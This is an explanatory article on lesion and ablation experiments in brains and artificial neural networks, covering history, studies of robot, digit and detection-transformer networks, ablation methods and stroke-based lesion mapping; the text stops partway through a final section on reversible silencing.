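# Biological and artificial neural networks compared through lesion and ablation experiments

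## What is a lesion experiment?

In a lesion experiment, researchers damage part of a brain, or find someone in whom illness has already damaged it, and see which abilities are lost in order to learn what that part does. The word "lesion" refers to the damage and, by extension, to the experiment. Ablation is the deliberate removal or silencing of a part for the same purpose. Physiologists began using this method on animals about two hundred years ago. In recent decades, psychologists and computer scientists have applied it to artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind image recognition and chatbots. The parts of these networks are stored as numbers, so an experimenter can delete any of them, restore them a second later and delete others.

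*Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on explaining how trained networks work internally, treats brain lesions and network ablations as the same kind of intervention, although brains and artificial networks are very different.

### Neurons and units

A neuron is a cell that receives signals from other neurons across small junctions called synapses. Some signals raise the neuron's voltage and others lower it. When the voltage crosses a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse along its output fibre that releases chemicals at its synapses with other neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, many of them with thousands of synapses. Learning changes the brain largely by strengthening or weakening synapses, depending on the activity on either side of them. Neurons also form new synapses and lose old ones. These changes continue throughout life, including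 after an injury.

The counterpart of the neuron in an artificial network is the unit. A unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight (the learned strength of that connection), adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and puts the sum through a simple function. With inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₙ and weights *w*₁ to *w*ₙ:

*a* = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

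The result *a* is the unit's activation for that input. A common choice of *f* leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a unit has inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 0.8 and −0.4, and a bias of 0.1. The sum is 0.8 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7, which is positive, so the activation is also 0.7. To ablate this unit, a researcher can replace the 0.7 with zero, or set the weights and bias to zero, and then run the rest of the computation as usual.

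Units are arranged in layers, each of which takes the activations of earlier layers as its input. Before training, the weights are random. The training program compares the network's output with the desired output, works out whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers it. It repeats this many times. After training, the weights normally stay fixed and store what the network has learned, while the activations change with every new input and represent what the network is currently processing.

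The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* points out that artificial neurons and synapses are radically simplified versions of the real ones, and that artificial networks are trained in a way that is nothing like how children usually learn. The researchers it describes, who study both biological and artificial networks, think the comparison is worth making largely because such different systems can produce similar behaviour.

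### Transformers

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. The list passes through a stack of blocks, and each block adds to the numbers instead of replacing them.

A block has two main kinds of part. Attention heads move information between positions: at the word "it", for instance, a head may bring in information from the noun that "it" refers to. The feed-forward layer then processes each position separately, using a large set of units of the sort described above. (Researchers also say "unit" for a single number in any layer's output.) Leaving out some rescaling steps, the arithmetic for the list *x* at one position is

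*x* → *x* + (output of the attention heads) → the new *x* + (output of the feed-forward layer)

If a researcher silences one head, its term drops out of the sum, but everything that earlier parts have added to the stream still reaches the later ones. The brain's language areas seem to be wired differently. The Transmitter describes them as densely interconnected by feedback loops, whereas data in a language model flow from input to output without looping.

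### Knowledge without an address

An operating system can report which part of the disk holds a phone number saved in a computer file, and erasing that part removes only that number. Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) call this explicit storage in *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*. They write that neural networks use implicit storage, in which the weights both store and process information and nobody can directly locate a given item.

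A language model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" need not contain any line of text to that effect. The word comes out because a very large number of multiplications and additions favour it, and many of the weights involved also take part in answers about other things. Implicit knowledge, in this sense, is what a network has learned and holds across its weights, with no address at which to look it up. (Psychologists also use the term for skills that people cannot put into words, such as balancing on a bicycle, which is a different idea.)

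Every weight in an artificial neural network is a number at a known place in a file, and anyone with the file can read it. But reading the weights doesn't show which knowledge depends on which weights. One way to start finding out is to remove some weights and see what goes wrong.

### Needed, active, sufficient

In a lesion experiment, researchers measure how well an intact system does a task, remove or silence one part, and measure again under the same conditions. If performance drops, they infer that the system needed the part for the task. The size of the drop is the part's causal importance. For example, if a network labels 90% of images correctly when intact and 60% without a certain layer, the layer's causal importance for that task is 30 percentage points. Removing other parts of the same size gives a useful comparison, since any large enough injury will do some harm.

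A brain region can be active during a task without being needed for it. Brain scans show which regions become more active while a person does something, but this is only a correlation. For example, parts of the prefrontal cortex are active when people deceive, but researchers still disagree about whether those parts are causally important for deception (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024). According to *Methods matter*, a primer on experimental interference with animal brains, researchers usually find activity that changes along with behaviour, then interfere with the region and look for an effect. *The dimensionalities of lesion-deficit mapping* holds that no other method applicable across the whole brain has power comparable to that of lesions to show that a region is necessary.

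In an artificial network, a unit's selectivity, or how much more strongly it responds to one kind of input than to others, can be a misleading guide to its role. Grace Lindsay, a neuroscientist at New York University, and her colleagues found units in an image network that became active only when certain objects were present. When they traced the flow of information, The Transmitter reports, they found that these units had nothing to do with the network's overall ability to identify things. Based on activity alone, the units would have been mistaken for the network's object detectors.

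A part's state is sufficient for a behaviour if putting the part into that state brings about the behaviour. To test this, an experimenter has to impose the state. In an artificial network, one can copy a part's activations from one input into the processing of another and see whether the output changes accordingly. He and colleagues note that a successful swap does not show that the part is necessary, because the network might have other ways of producing the same behaviour. A lesion gives no evidence of sufficiency. Removing a car's fuel pump stops the car, but this does not show that the pump could move the car by itself.

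The terms can be confusing here because the damage can also be "sufficient" for the deficit. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* explains that if a lesion of structure X impairs process Y, lesioning X is enough to impair Y, but damage elsewhere might also impair Y.

A part can matter even when removing it has little effect. In *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022) studied a tiny network that played the arcade game Space Invaders and scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play. They silenced each neuron in turn, then cut each connection in turn. Silencing the unit they labelled neuron 0 made little difference to the score, but cutting the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more harm than cutting any other connection. Lesioning neurons one at a time could not have revealed this. When they instead removed parts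 in many different combinations and averaged each part's contribution, neuron 0 ranked as the most influential neuron in the network.

That network was small enough for this kind of analysis, and its weights stayed fixed throughout. In a living brain, an injury also disturbs regions that look intact. Neurologists call the effect on distant regions diaschisis. *Methodological issues and controversies in research on cognitive disorders* lists changes in blood flow and in the balance of excitation and inhibition among these disturbances, and warns that locating a lesion is not the same as locating the lost function. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes the method as only quasi-experimental in human patients, because their lesions are not assigned at random and they may have had small strokes or a mild impairment before the damage under study.

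### Single and double dissociation

Researchers learn very little from a lesion that impairs every task, so they are mostly interested in selective deficits. Katharina Dobs, a psychology researcher at Justus Liebig University Giessen, and her team trained a network both to recognise 450 types of object and to name 1,700 celebrities from their faces. Suppose that removing one set of units from such a network makes it name faces badly but recognise objects as well as before. This pattern, in which a lesion impairs one task and spares another, is called a single dissociation.

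If removing a set of units impairs face naming but spares object recognition, this suggests that the units specialise in faces. However, naming faces may just be the harder task, in which case mild damage almost anywhere would impair it first. To rule this out, the researcher looks for another set of units whose removal impairs object recognition but spares face naming. Together, the two results form a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs task A and spares task B, and another does the reverse. Difficulty alone cannot explain both results, since each task would have to be harder than the other.

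Dobs's team found both patterns, according to The Transmitter. Disabling some units hurt performance on either faces or objects but not both, while a lesion in an early layer, which handles basic geometry, hurt both tasks equally. A double dissociation is a sign that two regions have clearly separate functions, according to He and colleagues, but how much it proves has long been disputed.

### From pigeons to programs

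The French physiologist Marie-Jean-Pierre Flourens did much to establish the method in the 1820s. He removed parts of the brains of pigeons and other animals and watched what they could still do. Animals without the cerebellum, at the back of the brain, lost coordination of their movements, and those without the cerebral hemispheres stopped acting of their own accord. Flourens concluded that these large divisions have different functions, but that each hemisphere works as a whole, with no separate areas for different faculties. A century later, Karl Lashley's experiments on rats gave the second conclusion new support.

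In 1861 Paul Broca, a surgeon in Paris, described a patient who could say little more than the syllable "tan" but seemed to understand what people said to him. After the man died, Broca found damage in his left frontal lobe. In 1874 Carl Wernicke described patients with roughly the reverse problem, fluent but jumbled speech and poor understanding, and linked it to damage further back on the left side. Such language impairments after brain damage are called aphasias. The two kinds of patient became the textbook example of a double dissociation, although the neurology of language has since proved more complicated than either man supposed.

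The patient H.M. is probably the best-known case of the twentieth century. After surgeons removed part of his medial temporal lobes, mainly the hippocampus, he could no longer form lasting new memories. Brenda Milner and her colleagues studied him, and *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* recounts that his memory loss led to the inference that the hippocampus is crucial for acquiring such memories.

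Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in the 1970s, in a tutorial on programs that understand speech. Engineers had designed every component of those programs but could not say how much each one contributed. Newell suggested removing components to see how performance changed.

### Two meanings of "ablation study"

Many machine-learning papers today include "ablation studies", but most of these are not lesion experiments. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (Hütten, Hölken and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual practice. To justify a new system's design, its designers leave out or replace one of its features, typically before training, and report how much worse the result is. Lillian and colleagues objected in 2018 that this is closer to a search for good settings than to a biological ablation. In the neuroscientific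 kind of study, which *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (Meyes, Lu and colleagues, 2019) also adopted, researchers damage the network after it has finished learning.

The two experiments can lead to opposite conclusions about the same part. DETR is a transformer that finds objects in photographs and draws a box around each one. When its designers trained a version without the entire encoder, the stage that builds up a description of the image, average precision fell by only 3.9 percentage points. Other changes lowered it more, so Hütten and colleagues predicted that the encoder's attention would be the least sensitive of the parts they planned to damage. They then set a random half of the weights that feed the encoder's attention in a trained DETR to zero, repeating this with 100 different random selections. The score for placing boxes fell by 39 points and the score for naming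 objects by 29, the largest losses for any part they tested.

The scores use different measures, so 3.9 and 39 can't be compared directly, but the change in ranking is clear. The likely reason is that a network trained without an encoder can learn to work without one, while a network trained with an encoder comes to depend on it and isn't retrained after the encoder is removed.

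## What did the first brain-style lesion studies of artificial networks find?

Psychologists began damaging small simulated networks in the 1980s, mostly to imitate the symptoms of patients. In 2018, Lillian and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University in Germany instead asked whether a network trained for a practical job ends up organised like a brain. They looked for, and reported finding, two features that they considered typical of brains. One was resistance to damage, which they illustrated with Phineas Gage, a railway foreman who survived an iron rod through his left frontal lobe and later drove a stagecoach. The other was localisation of function, meaning that different areas do different jobs.

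### A robot and a bent wire

The team's robot had to guide a metal loop along a curving wire without letting the two touch. The network that controlled it took in an image of the wire and output how far to move forward, how far to move sideways and how far to turn. Three layers processed the image, followed by a layer of 400 units and a layer of 200, which fed the three outputs. The network learned by reinforcement learning, trying out actions and adjusting its weights to earn more reward. It lost one point for each movement that made no progress.

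Lillian and colleagues trained this network from scratch five times, each time until it could move the loop along a wire. They divided the 200-unit layer into ten groups of neighbouring units, with 20 units each if the groups were equal. They set the weights and biases of one group to zero, ran the damaged network on 24 images, restored the group and went on to the next. For each image they recorded the sideways movement and the turn, and ignored the forward movement because it hardly varied. The two outputs for 24 images gave 48 numbers, or features, describing how the network responded without that group. Five networks with ten groups each gave 50 such descriptions.

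To see whether the same kinds of group appeared in every network, the team sorted the 50 descriptions with k-means, which divides data points into a chosen number of clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. They tried 2 to 12 clusters, and six fitted best. Three of the six clusters contained groups from all five training runs, and the other three contained groups from four. The team concluded that the units fill six loosely defined roles, and that each new training run produces corresponding regions. Removing groups of two of the types, for example, shifted the robot's movement strongly to the right, so these groups normally push it to the left. No single removal completely abolished an action, which the team took as a sign of resistance to damage.

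### How real are the six roles?

K-means always returns as many clusters as the user asks for, whether or not the data contain any. When *Drawing Lines in Psychological Space* (2026) applied it to random numbers, the clusters still had distinct average profiles, which someone could easily mistake for meaningful subgroups.

Lillian and colleagues measured how well their clusters were separated with the silhouette score. For each data point, let *a* be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster, and *b* its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's silhouette is

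*s* = (*b* − *a*) / (the larger of *a* and *b*)

and the score is the average over all points. A score near 1 means tight clusters that lie far apart, and a point with a silhouette of 0 lies on the border between two clusters. The six clusters scored 0.309. A point has roughly that silhouette if the members of its own cluster are 6.9 units away on average and those of the next cluster 10.

Researchers often take a score above 0.5 as evidence of clusters and one above 0.7 as strong evidence, according to *Statistical power for cluster analysis* (2020). *Classifying development stages of primeval European beech forests* treats scores below 0.25 as showing no substantial structure. By these standards, 0.309 is weak evidence of clusters. But the thresholds are rules of thumb, and data with many features seldom reach high scores even when the clusters are real.

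The score is more informative when compared with scores from data that has no clusters. *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression* made this comparison for clusters of patients based on brain scans. The best solution had three clusters and a silhouette of 0.34, slightly higher than the robot study's. Simulated data with no clusters scored that high about 19% of the time, so the scans gave no good reason to believe in the clusters. In another brain-scan study, *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, the clusters did pass this test and a second one against shuffled data.

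The robot study reports no such test. It does report that six clusters scored 4.9 interquartile ranges above the median score, while every other number of clusters scored within 1.5 of it. This is some evidence for six clusters over five or seven, but it doesn't establish that there are clusters at all, since the depression scans also had a best-scoring number of clusters.

Chance alone would mix the five trainings within each cluster about as much as the team observed. If the 50 groups were assigned at random to clusters of eight, each cluster would contain groups from 4.3 of the five trainings on average. About nine in ten clusters would contain at least four trainings, and about two in five would contain all five. The team found at least four in all six clusters and all five in three. They had also normalised the data from each training beforehand, which removes some of the differences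 that might have separated the trainings.

The team also found that removing a group of units shifted the output in one direction regardless of the image, which may have a simple explanation. Units in this layer turn negative sums into zero, so each unit can only move an output in one direction, set by the sign of the weight connecting them. The effects of 20 units will rarely cancel exactly, so removing the whole group will tend to shift the robot to the same side on most images. A network with random weights might well behave this way too, but the team didn't test this by lesioning an untrained network or a trained one with its weights shuffled.

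The researchers conceded that their division of the layer might be arbitrary. They grouped units by position, which may mean nothing in a layer where every unit receives the same inputs. Repeating the analysis with several random divisions of the same layer would have been a useful check. If those had produced the same six clusters, the clusters could not have reflected anything special about the original regions.

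Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, used this kind of control on image classifiers. They grouped units that had strong connections or correlated activity, lesioned each group, and compared the loss of accuracy with the loss from lesioning 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. More of their groups than expected were unusually important. On average, though, lesioning one of their groups did more harm than lesioning a random group in one large network (VGG-16), but slightly less in another (ResNet18). The groups also showed almost no sign of specialising in particular categories of image, and often seemed less specialised than random ones. So some sets of units in a trained network matter more than others of the same size, but much of the apparent localisation disappears when they are compared with random groups.

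A baseline with randomised weights can also strengthen a claim. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) scores units on how specialised their weights are, then repeats the scoring 5,000 times for each trained network with the direction of the weights randomised. On average, at most 0.000025% of the active units in the randomised versions reached the main threshold, far fewer than in the trained networks, so random weights are very unlikely to have produced that degree of specialisation. The robot study's result might also have held up against such a baseline, but its data are not enough to tell.

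### Resistance that training rewards

The evidence for resistance to damage has a different problem, which is that the networks were trained with units missing. Lillian and colleagues used dropout, a common technique that switches off a random selection of units at each step of training. If the output depends heavily on a few units, it goes wrong whenever they are off, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce that dependence. The dropout rate was 0.2, so about 40 of the 200 units were off at a time, whereas the lesions removed about 20.

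The networks lost fewer units in the experiment than dropout removed in an ordinary training step, so it would have been surprising if a lesion of that size had abolished an action. The comparison with the brain would need networks trained without dropout, or lesions much larger than the losses in training. It would also need to test whether a damaged network could still get the loop to the end of the wire, since small steering errors might add up along the way. The team compared outputs on stored images and did not report such a test.

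The authors described their results as a first step. They wanted finer lesions and more data, both of which are hard to get with a robot that learns in real time.

### Twenty units and ten digits

Two of the three authors continued with image classifiers, which are much easier to test. In their 2019 study, Meyes and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It had 20 units in its first hidden layer (a layer between input and output) and 10 in the second, and it labelled 94.6% of 10,000 test images correctly. They removed the 20 units one at a time. The effects varied enormously:

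| Unit removed | Loss of overall accuracy (percentage points) | Digits most affected |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 44.5 | 1, 4, 7 and 9, each down by more than 80 points |
| 3 | 25.4 | Many digits worse, but 5 improved by 5.7 points |
| 20 | 14.6 | Parts of 1, 6 and 9 |
| 19 | 11.6 | Mainly 1 |
| 6 | 1.4 | None in particular |

Losing a single unit nearly halved this network's accuracy, so it was not very resistant to damage. Unit 19 came closest to having a localised function, because losing it mostly harmed recognition of one digit. But it was much less important overall than unit 12, which served several digits. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives this kind of sharing as a reason why ablation alone can't fully reveal what a part does, since individual units often help to encode several concepts. When the team trained 20 more networks, the digits 1 and 4 tended to depend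 on a few units and the digit 2 on many, but some networks departed from the trend. This result is weaker than the robot study's claim that every training run produces the same set of roles.

The team also removed units in pairs to look for redundancy. If two units both carry the information needed to recognise a 6, the network can still recognise it after losing either one, but not after losing both. When the team removed units 12 and 19 together, the network mislabelled more than half of the 6s that it had labelled correctly after losing either one alone. Meyes and colleagues concluded that the two units represent some features of the digit redundantly.

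Paired lesions show that one unit can compensate for the loss of another, but they don't show that the two encode the same information. The network picks the digit with the highest score, so a lesion changes the answer only when it eliminates that digit's lead. Suppose the top digit leads by 10 points and each of two units contributes 6 points to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 4, so the answer stays the same. Removing both puts the digit behind by 2, so the answer changes. This would happen even if the two units detected entirely different parts of the digit.

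Another result suggested that researchers could estimate a unit's importance without lesioning it. The team compared each unit's incoming weights after training with its random starting weights, using a statistical test of whether the two sets came from the same distribution. The more the distribution had changed, the more accuracy the network generally lost without the unit. The four of the 20 units whose distributions had barely changed were also the ones whose removal did little harm. The correlation generally held across the 400 units of the 20 additional networks. Neuroscientists can't normally use this method because they have no record of an animal's synapses before it learned something.

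The same group soon found limits to such indicators. In *Under the Hood of Neural Networks*, Meyes, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues (2020) trained three larger networks on digits, Japanese characters and pictures of clothing. They mapped how active each unit was, how selective it was for one category, and how much its removal harmed each category. The three maps did not match. The units most selective for a category were not necessarily the most active when an image of it appeared, and neither measure was enough to identify the units whose loss did most harm. They also pointed out that harm from removing a unit does not show whether the unit is important by itself or just one link in an important path.

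### Retraining after the damage

Meyes and colleagues also tested a larger network, VGG-19, which sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Most of its layers consist of filters, each of which detects one small pattern anywhere in the image. The team removed up to 25% of the filters in a layer, choosing filters with similar weights. Layers 33 and 46 were the most sensitive, especially when 10% of their filters were removed. (The numbering counts intermediate steps as well as the 19 layers with weights.) Removing 25% of the filters in layer 40 did no more harm than removing 10%, perhaps because other filters carried the same information. Here too the loss was uneven across categories, and the network recognized some of them better after the damage.

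The team then tried to repair the network. They removed 25% of the filters in layer 33 or layer 46, kept the layers before the damage fixed, and trained the rest on the original photographs. They measured how often the correct category was among the network's five best guesses. Damage to layer 46 lowered this score by amounts that differed by up to 30 percentage points between runs. After one pass through the 1.2 million training images, the score was within one percentage point of its original value, whatever the size of the initial loss. Further passes helped only a little.

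The researchers also alternated between damaging a layer and retraining the network until about 80% of the layer's filters were gone. Even then, the network recovered to within four points of its original score. Evidently, a fifth of the filters in either layer is nearly enough for the task once later layers have adjusted.

We can't tell from this experiment how much of the original knowledge survived, because the retraining supplied 1.2 million photographs with the correct answers, and the network could have relearned what it had lost. A useful comparison would have been a network with just as few filters but new random weights in the damaged and later layers. If that network had needed many more training passes to reach the same score, this would have suggested that the damaged network had kept some of its knowledge.

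### Fragile and redundant parts of detection transformers

Meisen's group at the University of Wuppertal later applied the method to transformers. Hütten and colleagues compared DETR, the object detector whose encoder had proved sensitive, with two successors, Deformable DETR and DINO. In all three, a decoder turns the encoder's description of the image into boxes and names. The decoder starts from queries, which are learned lists of numbers that can each pick out one object. Some of its attention heads pass information between the queries (self-attention), and others bring in information from the encoder (cross-attention).

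The decoder's cross-attention was DETR's most fragile part after the encoder's attention. Zeroing half of the weights that feed it lowered the score for placing boxes by 26 percentage points. The score for naming objects held steady until half of the weights were zeroed. Zeroing half of the numbers in the queries lowered the box score by up to 9 points and the naming score by about 5. The same damage to the decoder's self-attention made almost no difference, and naming improved slightly.

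DETR's successors, Deformable DETR and DINO, generally withstood damage better. In Deformable DETR, each attention head looks at a handful of selected points instead of the whole image, and damage to the encoder's attention did about half as much harm as in DETR. The exception was its queries, where zeroing just 5% of the values lowered the score by about 6 points, although the loss at 50% was similar to DETR's. DINO's score fell the least of the three, and damaging the attention in any single block had almost no effect.

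DINO also did not need the learned content of its queries. Deleting all of that content left its box placement as good as before and raised its naming score by 1.15 points. Hütten and colleagues then trained DINO again with the content fixed at zero from the start. This version scored 81.1% for boxes and 86.9% for names, compared with 81.6% and 85.5% for a version trained in the usual way. Removing the content before or after training led to the same conclusion, unlike with DETR's encoder.

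The team attributes DINO's resilience to a training rule that uses errors in one decoder block's boxes to adjust both that block and the one before it. They think this spreads knowledge across blocks. That is plausible, but DINO differs from the other two models in several ways, and the team didn't test the rule by itself.

A part whose removal does no harm may be unused, or it may have a backup. The content of DINO's queries looks unused, since 58% of its numbers were close to zero, compared with about 4% in the other two detectors. The cross-attention in Deformable DETR's decoder seems more likely to have a backup, because damaging one block at a time hardly mattered, but damaging all the blocks at once made the boxes worse. As with the paired units in the digit network, this reasoning needs caution, because damaging every block also removes several times as many weights.

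## Is switching off a unit like injuring a brain?

Most of the experiments described so far disabled part of a network by setting numbers to zero, which seems the obvious counterpart of killing a neuron. The same unit can be disabled in several other ways, and the choice of method can change how much the unit appears to matter. Similarly, a stroke, an operation and a drug that temporarily silences a region can all affect the same brain area but cause different deficits.

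### Ways to damage a network

An experimenter can change a network's activations or its weights. The simplest change to an activation is zero ablation, which replaces it with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs, and resample ablation replaces it with the value it took on some other input, picked at random. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls all of these total ablations, because the replacement carries no information about the current input.

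Adding random noise to an activation is only a partial ablation, since some of the signal still gets through. Counterfactual ablation is also partial, because it replaces the activation with one from a second, closely similar input. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", an experimenter can take activations from the same sentence with different names. This removes the information about who is involved and preserves the information about the rest of the sentence.

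Masking sets chosen weights to zero, as Hütten and colleagues did with their detection transformers. Experimenters can also add noise to the weights or scale them all down by the same factor, which weakens every signal. Reinitialising a layer replaces its trained weights with random ones, like those it had before training, so the layer still sends signals but loses what it learned.

Cutting all the connections that leave a unit has the same effect as removing the unit, as Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) note in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*. Cutting the connections that enter it may leave it active, because its bias remains. The unit in the first section's example, with a bias of 0.1, would output 0.1 whatever the input. Most ways of damaging weights involve chance, so researchers have to damage the same network many times at each level of severity and average the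 results.

### Two verdicts on one unit

Suppose that a small network tells cats from dogs by computing a score:

score = *x* + *u* − 10

The network answers "cat" if the score is positive and "dog" if it is negative. The activation *x* is 3 for cats and −3 for dogs. The activation *u* is 9 or 11 equally often, regardless of the animal, so its mean is 10.

| Image | *x* | *u* | Intact score | Score with *u* set to 0 | Score with *u* set to its mean |
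|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 3 | 9 | 2 | −7 | 3 |
| Cat | 3 | 11 | 4 | −7 | 3 |
| Dog | −3 | 9 | −4 | −13 | −3 |
| Dog | −3 | 11 | −2 | −13 | −3 |

The intact network labels all four images correctly. Setting *u* to zero makes it label every animal a dog, so its accuracy falls to 50%. Setting *u* to its mean leaves its accuracy at 100%. The unit's causal importance is therefore 50 percentage points by zero ablation and none by mean ablation.

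Both results are correct. The network needs *u* to supply a value of about 10, because the rest of the calculation depends on it, but it doesn't need *u* for information about the picture. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and preserve what is constant. Researchers can use this to study a narrow language task while leaving general grammar processing intact. The result also depends on which inputs they choose. If the experimenter tested *x* on cats only, *x* would always be 3, and replacing it with its mean would change nothing.

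Zero is a natural value for some parts of a network but arbitrary for others. A unit that turns negative sums into zero is often at zero anyway, much like a neuron that isn't firing. The output of an attention head is a long list of numbers that may never all be zero in normal use. The mean can also be a value that a unit never takes. If a unit is at 0 for half of the inputs and at 10 for the other half, its mean is 5.

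### States the network never met in training

A common objection to ablation is that it puts the network into states that never arose in training. The later layers learned to process the activations that normally reach them, and may not process others correctly. The network might then fail because of these unfamiliar activations, even if the missing part did nothing useful.

Li and Janson distinguish the harm done by deletion, which removes information the network needs, from the harm done by spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing makes the network treat the input as a different one or as something unlike its training data. Zeroing *u* in the example is pure spoofing, because *u* carried no information about the animal, and setting it to zero made every picture look like a dog to the network.

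Resample ablation can also put a network in an unnatural state. Every replacement is a value that the part really took, but the values may never occur together, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose the activations of two units, plotted as a point, always lie within a circle of radius 5 around the origin. Both (5, 0) and (0, 5) are possible. If an experimenter takes the first unit's value from one input and the second unit's value from the other, the result is (5, 5), which is about 7.1 from the origin and outside the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce an unnatural state unless the distribution is shaped like a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three popular methods of intervening on trained networks, and all three pushed activations away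 from their normal distribution.

An unnatural state can even produce the expected behaviour for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues describe a circuit of three units whose outputs add up to a score for class A. Normal members of class A activate the first or second unit and never the third. To try to turn a member of class B into a member of A, the experimenter adds the average difference between the classes. In one of the two cases they work through, the score becomes positive, but only because the third unit has switched on. Someone who looked only at the score would think they had found how the circuit normally recognises A.

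Switching off a unit can put a network in an unnatural state, which makes lesion results harder to interpret. A drop in performance may come from that state rather than from the loss of the unit's function, and normal performance after a lesion may depend on a route that the intact network never uses. Many unnatural states do no harm, however, because the difference doesn't affect the output of later layers.

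Li and Janson answer the objection by choosing the replacement that does the least damage. Their method, optimal ablation, searches for the constant value that best preserves the network's usual output. They tested it on GPT-2 small, an early language model, using prompts like the one about Mary and John. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much harm as zeroing, 18% as much as resampling and 33% as much as mean replacement. Since the optimal constant carries no information about the particular prompt, they argue that the extra harm from the other methods must come from spoofing. On this task, then, almost 90% of a typical component's measured importance under zero ablation did not come from lost information.

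The ranking of components also changed. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking with the one from counterfactual ablation, which confuses the network relatively little. The rank correlation was 0.59 for zeroing, 0.83 for mean replacement and 0.91 for optimal ablation. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that stripping a language model down to the parts needed for one task meant keeping more parts when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with means.

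Even with the best constant, optimal ablation may disrupt the later layers a little. It also fits the constant to the task, so it would set *u* to 10 and *u* would appear unimportant, although the network cannot work without a suitable value in its place.

Another answer is to check how often the problem arises in practice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every normal test prompt and could activate only when an intervention pushed the model into an unusual state. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions had depended on them.

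Measuring how far an intervention had moved the activations from normal was a poor way to spot the bad cases. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing in every model. A better test forced each later unit back into the range it normally occupies when the model gives that answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. This test worked well when a pathway drove individual units outside their normal range, but it was unreliable when every unit stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

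Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and two Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on units outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% when they searched for ways to control the choice between "is" and "are" while excluding the part of the activations that carried the real signal. These results are reassuring for ordinary experiments on the older models, but the test would miss abnormal combinations of values that are each normal. The interventions were also meant to steer a model towards a chosen answer rather than disable part of it.

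The objection is weaker for networks trained with dropout, such as the robot networks of Lillian and colleagues. It also applies to brains, since an injured brain is in a state it has never been in before. But a brain starts to adjust, while an artificial network's weights stay the same.

### Strokes, scalpels and light

Most lesion studies of people rely on strokes. In the most common kind, a clot blocks an artery, and the tissue it supplies begins to die within minutes. The shape of the damage therefore depends on the blood vessels, whose branches don't follow the boundaries between functional areas.

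This can mislead researchers who try to locate a function. Suppose that only damage to area A impairs speech, but the same artery also feeds area B, so strokes usually damage both. Patients with damage to B will tend to have impaired speech, so B will look important too. Using brain scans of 581 stroke patients, Mah and colleagues (2014) found in *Human brain lesion-deficit inference remapped* that the typical patterns of damage consistently shift the apparent location of a function away from its true one. Repeating the study with new patients does not expose the error, because their strokes follow the same vessels. An experimenter with an artificial network can avoid this error by removing each part separately.

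Degenerative diseases work more slowly. In semantic dementia, for example, the front parts of the temporal lobes waste away over years, and patients gradually lose their knowledge of what words and objects mean. By the time researchers test them, the rest of the brain has long been adapting. The damage also has no sharp edge, since tissue around the worst area may be partly affected.

Surgeons can choose where they cut, as they did with H.M., and in animals researchers can remove a region precisely. But cutting out tissue also severs fibres that pass through it to connect other regions. To avoid this, researchers sometimes inject a toxin that kills nerve cells but spares the passing fibres. People who have brain surgery usually have a disease such as epilepsy, so their brains may have been organised unusually before the operation.

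Reversible silencing is the closest biological equivalent of ablating a unit and then restoring it, because researchers can compare the same animal with a region active and with it silenced. The drug muscimol, which imitates one of the brain's own inhibitory chemicals, can silence a region for hours. In optogenetics, researchers genetically alter neurons so that light controls their activity, and can then silence and release them within milliseconds.

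All of these injuries can cause diaschisis, a disturbance in brain areas far from the damage. Constantin von Monakow, a neurologist in Zurich, introduced the term in 1914. Neurons depend on a steady flow of signals from elsewhere, and when an injury cuts off that flow, healthy neurons may become less active. After a stroke in one cerebral hemisphere, for instance, the opposite half of the cerebellum often uses less energy and receives less blood, although the stroke did not damage it.

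Ablation has distant effects in artificial networks as well, since every later layer receives altered input. In a network without loops, though, the disturbance travels only forwards and is the same each time the experimenter repeats the test, whereas in a brain it can travel in both directions and change from day to day.

### When silencing does more harm than removal

*Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy et al., 2015) reports that, in two species, temporarily silencing a brain region harmed a skill more than permanently removing the region did. If the region were needed for the skill, removing it should have done at least as much harm.

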